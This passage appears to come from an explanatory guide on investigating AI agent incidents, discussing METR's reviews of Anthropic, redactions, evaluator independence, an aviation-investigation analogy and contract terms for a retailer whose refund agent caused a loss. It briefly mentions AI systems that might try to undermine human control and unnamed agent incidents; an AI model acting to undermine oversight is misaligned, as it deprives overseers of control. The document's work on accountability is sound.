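Redactions can still weaken a review that nobody can veto. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates in November. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. His second reason is serious, because a safety report shouldn't help competitors move faster. An incident report should need fewer redactions, because readers mainly want to know what the agent did and which safeguards failed.

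In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check however well it behaved, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

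The October terms address part of this problem, because Anthropic gave up its veto and METR can now object publicly to redactions. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and could end the arrangement. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents under its own legal authority. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, but they don't choose the investigator or approve the report. No voluntary agreement can provide the same protection, and an investigator with legal powers also wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

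Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, writes in her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators have no equivalent of the standards that auditors use to check a company's accounts. She argues that the field can't develop such standards if outsiders have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Her argument favours publishing the evidence wherever possible, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

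### Choosing an investigator

For a retailer with a €9,560 loss, an engineer who didn't build the refund tool and an accountant who can read the payment export could do most of the investigation in a few days. The retailer doesn't need an outside organisation such as METR. The investigators should report to someone who did not approve the agent's launch, since that approval may be among the causes.

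The case for an outside investigator is stronger if the call harmed people outside the company, if the companies involved dispute the facts, or if one party holds most of the evidence. More than one party may investigate the same event. For example, Irregular, the security company that worked with Anthropic on its July review, is also running its own investigation. When this happens, the parties should exchange their raw records as well as their conclusions, so that each can check the evidence behind the other's account.

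The retailer can borrow some terms from the disputes over METR. The day before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. A contract with the agent's vendor could promise an investigator the complete decision trace, a test copy of the tool as it was on the day of the incident, and time with the engineers who wrote it. The vendor could remove trade secrets and customers' data, but the investigator should be free to say what kind of material is missing and whether it affects the findings. These terms are much easier to agree before an incident, when neither company knows which of them will have more reason to withhold information.
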